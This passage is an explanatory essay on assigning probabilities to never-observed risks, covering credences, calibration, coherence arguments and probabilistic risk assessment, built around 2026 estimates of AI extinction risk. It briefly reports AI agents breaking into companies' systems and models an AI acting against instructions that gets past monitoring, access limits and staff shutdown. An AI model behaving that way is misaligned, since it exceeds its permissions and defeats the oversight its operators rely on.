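# Estimating the probability of risks that have never happened: Bayesian priors, expert judgement and bias

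## What a probability means when there are no past cases

People put probabilities on events that have never happened, such as an all-out nuclear war, a meltdown at a reactor that nobody has yet built, or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For common events, a probability comes from counting past cases, such as the number of accidents per journey. For events without a record, it has to come from physics, the history of a system's parts, or the judgement of people who know the field. The result expresses how strongly somebody believes that the event will happen. Philosophers, risk analysts and forecasters disagree about how much such a number means, now most publicly in the case of AI.

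### The estimates of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies whether AI systems will keep to human intentions, backed him. Hubinger's own estimate, not Anthropic's, was that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He rated the risk from the models then available as low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, but was worried about much more capable successors.

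The BBC programme Newsnight then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the figure. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him more fully. He also said that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

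Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the 10% in a podcast interview, saying it "is not grounded on science" (summarised in Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Yet in an earlier interview he had given a "0 per cent chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world (quoted in Hindustan Times, *'0 per cent chance'*), and that estimate was not based on a count of past cases either.

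Other public figures' estimates vary widely. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. From the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Scribner quotes only a comparison, that the outcome is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Some of this spread comes from speakers having different events in mind, not from disagreement. Amodei's range is for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean that everyone dies. News stories also attach Hinton's "10% to 20%" to different events. It is the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades in Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, the chance of societal collapse in Scribner, and the chance of "catastrophic harm" in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's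 Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. In an older interview that Fortune reported, it was the chance that AI systems take control. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than catastrophe as a whole, and most people should give it a lower one.

Differing dates cause the same problem. Huang spoke of 2030, and Hubinger of the next ten years. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over a decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. It would be less if most of the risk comes from later systems. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which makes the same 10% a much more alarming claim.

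Even if everyone agreed on one event and one date, it would still be unclear what the 10% is a percentage of. Constantin reported that Hinton answered Huang in October by saying he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works as advice, but a bus company could get its 10% from its accident records, and no such records exist for the end of humanity.

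### Frequency and credence

"Probability" has two meanings here. One is *frequency*, the share of similar cases in which an event occurs. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The frequency of white is 40%, which anyone can check by repeatedly drawing a ball, putting it back and counting how often it is white.

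In problems that don't involve drawing from an urn, somebody has to decide which cases are similar. The set they choose is the *reference class*, and the frequency of the event within it is the *base rate*. If 3 of every 100 drivers in a town crashed last year, the base rate for the reference class "drivers in that town" is 3%. A nineteen-year-old who drives there at night also belongs to the classes of teenage drivers and night drivers, each with its own base rate.

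A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is exactly as confident of rain tomorrow as of drawing a white ball from that urn has a credence of 0.4, or 40%, in rain. It takes an argument to show that credences should follow the same rules of probability as draws from an urn, and the usual arguments are based on betting and accuracy. Risk analysts already use credences, which they call subjective probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subjective probability as a statement about an assessor's beliefs given the knowledge available, and recommends comparing it with the chances of coin tosses and dice rolls. Hinton's 10% lies between the chances of three heads in a row (12.5%) and four (6.25%), and the 1% he thought foolish lies between the chances of six and seven.

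People can check a forecaster's record against outcomes, but they cannot check a single credence the way they would check a count of balls. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 17% probability, about 17% of them happen. The essayist at Astral Codex Ten rests much of his case on calibration. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, might give a 17% probability to the impeachment of an American president, and an oil trader who used the team's numbers would do better over the years than one who made up his own. The team's record therefore gives the 17% support that a made-up 38% would lack, even though there is no series of identical presidencies in which to count impeachments.

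This is a good answer to the claim that probabilities for one-off events are always meaningless. It is weaker for AI extinction, because the record comes from questions that have since been answered. It takes judgement to decide whether the same skill extends to a wholly different kind of question, and the essayist grants that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about politics.

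Calibration also has a gap. A forecaster who gives every day a 30% chance of rain, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone with a picnic to plan. Forecasting tournaments therefore score each forecast against its outcome, and the penalty has to be of the right kind. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is one example: it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so that lower is better. A forecaster whose credence is 10% and who reports 10% expects a penalty of

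0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09.

If she reports 0% or 20% instead, the expected penalty rises to 0.10, and at 50% it is 0.25. She therefore does best to report her honest estimate, though only slightly better than with 0% or 20%. If the errors were not squared, she would expect a penalty of 0.18 for the honest 10% and 0.10 for zero, so her best choice would be to report zero and hide her doubts.

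### Two coins

A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads. If a coin is certainly biased but nobody knows which way, the credence in heads on the next flip is also 50%, because there is no more reason to expect heads than tails. Astral Codex Ten gives the same answer for an object that may not be a coin at all, with two groups of outcomes arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails".

The three cases have the same probability but differ in the source of the doubt. With the fair coin, the doubt comes from randomness in the world, which risk analysts call aleatory or stochastic uncertainty. With the biased coin, much of it comes from ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. In practice, as Wilson and colleagues explain, more knowledge can reduce ignorance, but some randomness always remains.

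Suppose a biased coin comes from a workshop that makes two models in equal numbers, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. Before any flip, the credence that the coin is the heads-heavy model is 50%. This is the *prior*, the credence held before a given piece of evidence. A head is three times as probable from the heads-heavy model as from the other, and this factor of three is the *likelihood ratio*. One head therefore moves the odds on the heads-heavy model from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises the credence to 75%. This is the *posterior*, the credence after the evidence. The credence that the next flip will be heads also rises, from 50% to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

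Each further head triples the odds. After ten heads the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, and the credence in heads on the next flip is just under 75%. A longer run of heads would barely change that credence, because almost no uncertainty about the model is left and the coin still lands tails one time in four.

After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next flip is still 50% only for someone who is completely sure the coin is fair. A fair coin gives ten heads in a row about once in 1,024 tries, so someone who had allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the coin had heads on both sides should now think this slightly more likely than not.

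Estimating the risk from AI is more like predicting a toss of the biased coin than of the fair one, because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance about how hard it will be to control systems much more capable than people. One person might think control will be either fairly easy or close to impossible, give the second possibility about one chance in ten, and so estimate a 10% risk of disaster. Another might also say 10%, but because they think even well-understood systems would carry that much risk of accident. Only the first person should expect research to move their estimate far from 10%.

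### From car crashes to loss of control

Whether a risk has past cases is a matter of degree. Risks differ in how much of a record they have and in how well that record supports conclusions about the event in question.

Car accidents are a well-documented risk. Many thousands happen every year, on much the same roads and in much the same cars as the year before, so an insurer can price next year's policies from last year's claims. The insurer still has to use judgement in choosing a reference class, and needs more of it when a carmaker puts a new kind of self-driving car on the road.

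Nobody has ever seen a ten-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth, but there are records of smaller impacts. In 2013 a rock about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. We can scale up from small impacts to large ones using physical laws tested in many other settings. At the same speed and density, an asteroid with ten times the diameter has a thousand times the mass and energy. Telescopes show roughly how many bodies of each size cross the Earth's path, and old craters offer a check.

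A new nuclear reactor design that has never run has no accident record. The same kinds of pumps, valves and diesel generators have run for decades in other plants, so engineers know how often they fail. To estimate the probability of an accident, the engineers have to combine those failure rates using their own model of how one failure leads to another, and that model can leave out a sequence that nobody thought of.

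Loss of control over advanced AI is even further removed from past cases. It has not happened, and the systems that would cause it do not exist yet, so, unlike a pump, they have no failure record. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Scribner, found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

Still, "nothing observed" would now be too strong. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, and Google acknowledged that its Gemini agents had got into three real companies' systems during a security test, according to NDTV Profit. Physics lets us work out a large asteroid impact from small ones like Chelyabinsk, but nobody has a tested law that leads from a break-in at one company to the loss of control over a whole society. Two people can therefore study the same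 incident report and reach very different credences.

A reference class doesn't settle the probability either. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times article point to nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, feared disasters that people averted by fixing problems as they arose. That record deserves some weight, but it is biased, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. The essayist at Astral Codex Ten starts with the wider class of all technologies and takes a low prior from the fact that hardly any of them threatened the world. He then observes that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so counting technologies isn't enough to estimate the risk from AI.

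### What the number claims

A person who gives a 10% probability to AI causing human extinction within ten years is making a definite claim. She thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction, and she would treat the risk roughly as she treats the chance of tossing three heads in a row. She must also give at least 10% to any broader event that includes extinction. Her estimate is more exact than the word "unlikely". In an example from Astral Codex Ten, reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but anyone planning for them would want to distinguish them.

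Huang is right that her 10% is not a measurement. No instrument or experiment produced it, and a second researcher with the same information could reach 2% or 40% without making an arithmetic error. Huang's zero is not a measurement either, and if he meant it literally, it is the most confident figure of all. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, while a probability of exactly zero leaves none. No evidence can ever raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Huang probably meant only that the risk is too small to bother with, which is open to argument.

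Waiting will not settle the argument neatly either. If humanity is alive and well in 2036, that will match what Huang expected, but Hubinger's figure, if it is not far above 10%, also implies that this outcome is much more likely than not.

Like the 50% for the two coins, a bare 10% doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. The essayist at Astral Codex Ten doesn't consider this a defect. He would give the same tiny probability to the idea that vaccines cause autism, which dozens of good studies have tested, and to the idea that drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. Anyone who wants to know what supports the figure can ask. Risk analysts such as Wilson and colleagues instead want every probability to come with a description of the knowledge behind it and a grade of strong, moderate or weak for that knowledge. Even a careful assessment will get a weak grade if there is little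 data on the subject.

Hinton gave a probability of 10% and also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. He had told CNN in August that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports. These statements are consistent, because a person can hold a credence while admitting that it rests on weak knowledge. Headlines, however, tend to give the number without the caveat. In the older interview reported by Fortune, he had also said he thought nearly all experts could agree only that the probability of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%.

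## Why degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability

Suppose a woman is 60% confident that a rocket launch will succeed and 60% confident that it will fail. If these were frequencies, she would have miscounted, because the two cannot add up to more than 100%. But a degree of belief is not a count, so we need a different argument to show that she has made a mistake.

Probability has three basic rules. A claim that is certain to be true has probability 1, no claim has a probability below 0, and when a claim can come true in several ways that exclude one another, its probability is the sum of theirs. Catastrophe includes both extinction and cases with survivors, so its probability is the sum of the two, and nobody can consistently think extinction more probable than catastrophe. Philosophers call credences that obey these rules *coherent*, and they have four main arguments for coherence.

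### The Dutch book

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched the oldest argument for this in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. The argument uses a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. It assumes that someone with a credence of 0.6 in the claim should regard 60 cents as a fair price for buying or selling the ticket. It also assumes that if she regards each of several trades as fair, she should be willing to make them all together.

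A bookmaker sells the woman one ticket on the launch succeeding and one on it failing. She pays $1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the rocket does. If she had been only 40% confident of each outcome, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1 from her. A set of bets that loses money in every case is a Dutch book. Smaller errors lead to smaller losses. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, credences of 0.51 in an outcome and 0.51 in its opposite lead to a certain loss of 2 cents.

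Someone who gives extinction a probability of 10% and catastrophe only 5% has the same problem. She would buy an extinction ticket for 10 cents and sell a catastrophe ticket for 5 cents, which leaves her 5 cents down. She can never win that back, because extinction is also a catastrophe, so whenever her ticket pays, she has to pay out on the one she sold.

De Finetti proved that if someone's credences break the rules of probability, a Dutch book can be made against them, meaning a set of bets that they consider fair but that guarantees them a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and others proved the converse, that no Dutch book can be made against credences that follow the rules. To conclude that credences should follow the rules, we only need to add the premise that it is irrational to have credences that make a certain loss look fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch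 Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, and there has been much debate about what he meant to show and whether any version of the argument works.

One objection is that people can refuse the bets. Ramsey replied that everyone bets constantly, if only by walking to the station in the belief that the train will run. A bet on human extinction seems pointless because nobody would be around to collect, but someone who doubts it will happen can hand over the money now and get it back with interest if the world survives. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) explains how de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage later made the argument without a bookmaker. In their game, a player receives a dollar, states a number for each claim on a list, and pays back a penalty that depends on how far the numbers were from the truth. If the penalty is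 the Brier score averaged over the two claims, the woman's 0.6 and 0.6 cost her 26 cents whatever happens, while 0.5 and 0.5 would have cost her 25.

A harder objection, made by the philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara in 1979, is that losing money has nothing to do with whether a belief is true. Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, replied that the money only dramatises an inconsistency. The two launch tickets are together worth exactly $1, but the woman values them at $1.20 when she considers them one at a time. Joyce accepts this reading but thinks it falls short, because it shows an inconsistency in what the woman will pay for things and leaves unclear what is wrong with her beliefs.

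She can also avoid a sure loss to the bookmaker without making her credences coherent. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has a decision method that works with some incoherent credences and avoids every Dutch book. It values a set of bets as a whole, using her credence that the total payoff will exceed each possible amount. She would then pay 60 cents for either ticket alone but only $1 for the pair, since she is certain that the pair pays $1. Once she holds one ticket, she would pay only 40 cents for the other. This pricing seems odd, but it shows how much the Dutch book argument depends on assuming that fair trades stay fair when combined.

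### Savage's axioms

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage started from a person's preferences among acts, without assuming prices or credences. An act is anything that leads to a definite result in each possible state of the world. For example, taking an umbrella keeps you dry if it rains, but you have to carry it whether it rains or not.

Savage then set out axioms that he thought a reasonable person's preferences would satisfy. For any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness), and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If two acts have the same result in some states, she ignores those states when choosing between them, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. She ranks results the same way whichever state occurs. If she would rather stake a small prize on rain than on snow, she would rather stake a large prize on rain too.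 The most important of the remaining, more technical axioms is that she can divide the possible states as finely as she likes, for instance by adding more coin tosses.

Savage proved from these axioms that her preferences must be exactly those of someone who has coherent credences, assigns a value (a utility) to each result, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. Only one set of credences fits her preferences. The utilities are also fixed, except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

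Her choices also show what her credences are. If she would rather bet on the launch failing than on three heads in a row, but would rather bet on two heads in a row than on the launch failing, with the same prize for each bet, her credence in failure is between 12.5% and 25%. Comparisons with longer sequences of tosses narrow the range further. However, the theorem shows only that she chooses *as if* she had these credences, and a critic can doubt that she has any such numbers in her head.

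Completeness is the axiom most open to doubt when the event has no precedent. Suppose someone is asked whether she would rather win a prize if people lose control of AI within ten years or if a coin lands heads four times in a row. She may neither prefer one bet nor be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to one of the prizes would make her prefer that bet, but it may not. Forcing her to choose would produce an answer, but not necessarily one that reveals a belief she already had.

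Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, found the best-known case in which vague knowledge leads people to break Savage's axioms. In his 1961 example an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each of them black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and there are four possible bets on it:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
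|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Bet A pays on red, B on black, C on red or yellow, and D on black or yellow, all for the same prize. Many people prefer A to B and D to C, because they know that a third of the balls are red and two thirds are black or yellow. No single set of credences fits both choices. Preferring A to B means thinking red more probable than black, and preferring D to C means thinking the opposite, since yellow pays the same in both. Strictly, these people violate the sure-thing principle rather than completeness, as they have no trouble choosing. But their choices suggest that they have no single probability for black, which also makes options hard to compare. Ellsberg reported that Savage,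 who formulated the sure-thing principle, had himself wanted to stick to such choices when tested.

Savage's defenders reply that his axioms describe how people ought to choose, whatever they actually do. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, gave them a good argument in the same year. Suppose a coin toss decides which bet a player gets. The first plan gives her A on heads and D on tails, and the second gives her B on heads and C on tails. She prefers A to B and D to C, so the first plan gives her the bet she prefers whichever way the coin lands, and she ought to prefer that plan. But both plans give her the same 50% chance of $100 whatever ball comes out.

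Raiffa's argument makes the pattern of choices Ellsberg described look like a mistake, at least for a player who can toss a coin. The argument does not help someone who cannot compare two options at all, and some philosophers would represent her beliefs by a range of probabilities.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox asked how anyone could reason consistently about uncertain claims. His approach involves no choices or bets.

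Cox assumed that the plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a single real number, and that the plausibility of the claim's negation depends only on that number. He also assumed that the plausibility of two claims both being true depends only on how plausible one of them is and how plausible the other would be if that one were true.

Suppose a reactor accident happens when the plant loses outside power, the backup generator fails, and the operators do not restore cooling in time. To judge how plausible the accident is, an engineer can first combine the power cut with the generator failure and then bring in the operators' failure. Or she can combine the generator failure with the operators' failure, supposing a power cut, and then bring in the power cut. Both methods should give the same answer because they describe the same accident. Cox showed that, given some smoothness assumptions,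 they always agree only if she multiplies the plausibilities, perhaps after rescaling them. His assumption about negation then implies that the rescaled plausibilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, so rescaled plausibilities follow the rules of probability. Later writers found gaps in the proof, and in 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern built a counterexample with only finitely many claims, so the theorem needs further assumptions.

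The woman with the rocket need not be breaking any of Cox's rules with her 0.6 and 0.6, because she might be using a different scale, on which 0.6 means an even chance. If all her numbers were ordinary probabilities raised to the power of 0.74, an even chance would be about 0.6, and she could reason with them perfectly well. She goes wrong only if she treats them as probabilities, for instance by paying 60 cents for each ticket.

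Critics object mainly to Cox's starting assumption that the plausibility of every claim is a single real number. This means that for any two claims, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible, which is much like Savage's completeness assumption. A single number also seems to leave out how much evidence there is. Some rival systems use two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports a claim and another for how far it leaves the claim possible.

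Part of this objection has a good answer. New evidence can change two equal credences by different amounts, as with the fair coin and the workshop coin, and this reflects the difference in knowledge behind them. But this answer doesn't help a person who has no definite number to begin with.

### Accuracy

Joyce wanted an argument about belief alone, without money or preferences. He first distinguishes guessing from estimating. If a baseball player gets five hits, a guess of three is as wrong as a guess of nine, but three is the better estimate because it is closer. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A rational person wants her credences to be close to the truth values, just as she wants her plain beliefs to be true.

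The simplest measure of closeness is squared error. If the launch succeeds, the woman's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If it fails, the two terms swap and the total is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So she can know before the launch that 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth than her own credences.

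A drawing shows why this always works for squared error. The credence in success runs along the bottom of a square, and the credence in failure runs up the side. Success is the corner (1, 0), failure is the corner (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the diagonal between them. The woman is at (0.6, 0.6), off the diagonal. If she moves to the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), she gets closer to both corners, by Pythagoras' theorem. In Joyce's own example, the credences are 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3.

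Only some coherent pairs are sure to be better than hers. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, do much better if the launch succeeds but much worse if it fails. A coherent pair beats her 0.6 and 0.6 in both cases only if its credence in success is between about 0.49 and 0.51.

The argument so far depends on squaring the errors. If we add the plain distances instead, her 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as 0.5 and 0.5. No coherent pair does better in both cases, so the argument fails.

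Joyce therefore proves the result for every measure of accuracy that meets six conditions, rather than assuming squared error. Some of the conditions are hard to dispute. For example, moving one credence closer to the truth, with the rest unchanged, must always improve accuracy. This condition alone rules out calibration as the measure. Suppose two of four claims are true. Someone who gives all four 50% is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives the true ones 100% and the false ones 10% and 0% is slightly miscalibrated, although all her credences are nearer the truth than the first person's.

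Joyce's symmetry condition is less obvious. It requires that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, a compromise that leans towards one must be as accurate as a compromise that leans equally far towards the other. This excludes plain distance and a large family of similar measures. The philosopher Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce had given no good reason to exclude plain distance, which many people would think the most natural measure.

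More recent versions of the argument allow a better reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, they usually rely on the assumption that the measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the honest report has the best expected score. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the result holds for a wide class of such rules. Plain distance is not proper, because a forecaster who believes 10% would have to regard zero as more accurate than her own opinion. Few people would accept that implication, but the reply assumes that coherent credences are at least reasonable to hold. Someone who rejects coherence altogether might not grant this, and Pruss argues that such a person has three plausible replies to the accuracy arguments.

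Joyce admits that exact credences are a "useful fiction", since a sensible person has no definite degree of belief in many claims. He therefore requires only that at least one way of making such a person's vague opinions exact follow the rules of probability. If none did, the person would be less accurate than they could be, whatever numbers they chose.

### Whether the number adds anything

None of these arguments shows that a person ought to put a number on AI extinction at all. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends doing so on practical grounds. He points out that a number is more exact than "unlikely", and he answers the charge of false precision with studies that have found that when the best forecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. If anyone still insists that such numbers aren't really probabilities, Alexander offers to call them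 "shmrobabilities" and use them in the same way.

He does not think a probability can replace an argument. People arrive at a probability by weighing the arguments, formally or informally. When people mention that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, they are reporting what a well-informed person believes, and anyone who wants Bengio's reasons would need to read his work.

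Critical rationalists, who follow Karl Popper in holding that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, think this gives too much weight to the numbers. Masrani (2020) argued this in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a reply to an older essay by Alexander and to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord starts from what he takes to be the view of experts, that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines another expert who answers that the chance is only 0.00001%. Nobody learns anything from this exchange, because each of them has offered a feeling of confidence instead of an argument. Masrani works on Bayesian methods in machine learning and does not object to probabilities that are tied to data, real or simulated.

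In Alexander's older essay, a president learns that an alien craft is approaching. He has no statistical model of alien visits, but he would alert the military and not banana plantations. Alexander concludes that the president must think an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani answers that the president needs no probability. He can think of possible actions, criticise each one, and act on whichever survives. Alerting the plantations fails at once because it would achieve nothing. This approach also encourages people to look for new options. For example, when a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, the useful advice was to consider going part-time or taking leave.

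Masrani is right that a number given without reasons leaves critics nothing to examine, and that good decisions often depend on finding a better option. But criticism often fails to narrow the options to one. Masrani agrees that AI risk deserves time and resources, but a government that agrees with him still has to decide how much to spend on it and how much on pandemics. It can't do that without some view of how probable each disaster is, even if nobody writes the view down. Masrani makes this kind of judgement himself when he says that alerting the plantations "won't accomplish anything", because he is assuming that aliens probably don't want bananas.

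### What coherence leaves open

The rules of probability allow both Ord's figure and the imagined expert's, so coherence does not settle their disagreement. Masrani adds a third speaker, who puts the chance more than a thousand times higher than one half. The rules exclude this third figure because no probability can exceed 100%.

Two people can follow the rules of probability and still disagree widely about the risk of extinction. One might give extinction a probability of 0.001% and survival 99.999%, while the other gives extinction 90% and survival 10%. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either of them, and both can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and Cox's rules. Neither can find credences that are sure to be more accurate than their own, because the second person will be closer to the truth if extinction happens and the first if it doesn't.

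Coherence does limit which estimates a person can combine with her other beliefs. Suppose the first person also thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI during the period, and a 10% chance that, if they do, everyone will die before it ends. These beliefs imply at least a 1% chance of extinction, a thousand times her stated figure of 0.001%. She has to change at least one of the three numbers, but she could restore consistency by lowering either 10% or by raising the 0.001%.

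## How risk assessment works without a record of failures

In the example of losing control of AI, multiplying two 10% chances gave a 1% risk of extinction. Engineers do the same kind of calculation for reactors and spacecraft, with many more steps. They split an accident that has never happened into smaller events, many of which have happened often, give each event a probability, and combine the probabilities. They call this *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA).

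### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose an engineer wants to know the chance that a reactor's emergency power fails when the plant needs it. The plant has two backup generators that share a fuel tank. Losing one generator does no harm, so she joins the two generator failures with an AND gate, which means that both must happen. An empty tank is enough on its own to cut the power, so she joins it to the generator branch with an OR gate. If each generator fails to start one time in 50, independently of the other, both fail one time in 2,500. If the tank is empty one time in 1,000, the chance of having no emergency power is

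1 − (1 − 1/2,500) × (1 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0014,

or about 1 in 700. Most of that comes from the tank, so a better fuel gauge would do more good than a third generator. She can learn this from the tree even if her failure rates are only roughly right.

An event tree works forwards from something going wrong, splitting into two branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Suppose an AI system inside a company starts acting against its instructions. Four safeguards could prevent serious damage: monitoring software, limits on what the system can access, staff who can shut it down, and outside defenders who protect other companies' computers. If each safeguard, taken alone, has a 10% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

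But all four might fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is much more capable than its tests showed, and that in this case each safeguard fails 70% of the time. Otherwise each fails one time in 30. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30), so someone who studied them one at a time would notice no difference. The chance that all four fail is now

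0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × (1/30)⁴ ≈ 0.024,

or about 1 in 42, which is 240 times as high.

| Safeguard | Chance of failure, taken alone | Chance of failure once the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10% | 10% |
| Access limits | 10% | 50% |
| Shutdown by staff | 10% | 69% |
| Outside defenders | 10% | 70% |

Multiplying the right-hand column gives the correct total because each figure takes the earlier failures into account. Multiplying the middle column is correct only if the failures are independent, in which case the four estimates of 10% give a total of 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards always failed together, the total would be 1 in 10. The total could also be anywhere in between, or below 1 in 10,000 if the failure of one safeguard makes the others less likely to fail.

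### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. No American power reactor of the type his team studied had melted down, but the team had failure rates for many of the parts. They put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and their summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

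Many critics objected less to the trees than to how confidently the results were stated. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had counted small leaks and operators' mistakes among the important causes of accidents, so the accident improved PRA's reputation.

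The team also knew that failures could have a common cause. When they could not work out how closely failures were linked, they sometimes took the geometric mean of two probabilities, one assuming the failures were independent and the other assuming they always happened together. For the four safeguards above, this gives √(0.0001 × 0.1), or about 1 in 316. This is much closer to 1 in 42 than the 1 in 10,000 that independence gives, but nothing about the safeguards implies that the midpoint is correct. A common cause can disable almost every backup at once, as in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out nearly all its backup generators.

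The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. He reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman noted that 121 of about 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24.

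NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, as managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. NASA changed the Shuttle after each accident, so no single figure is right for all 135 flights, but the managers' estimate was far too low. The engineers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate of about 1 in 68, although Feynman collected it after the loss of Challenger, so the engineers already knew about one of the two accidents.

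### A probability for a frequency

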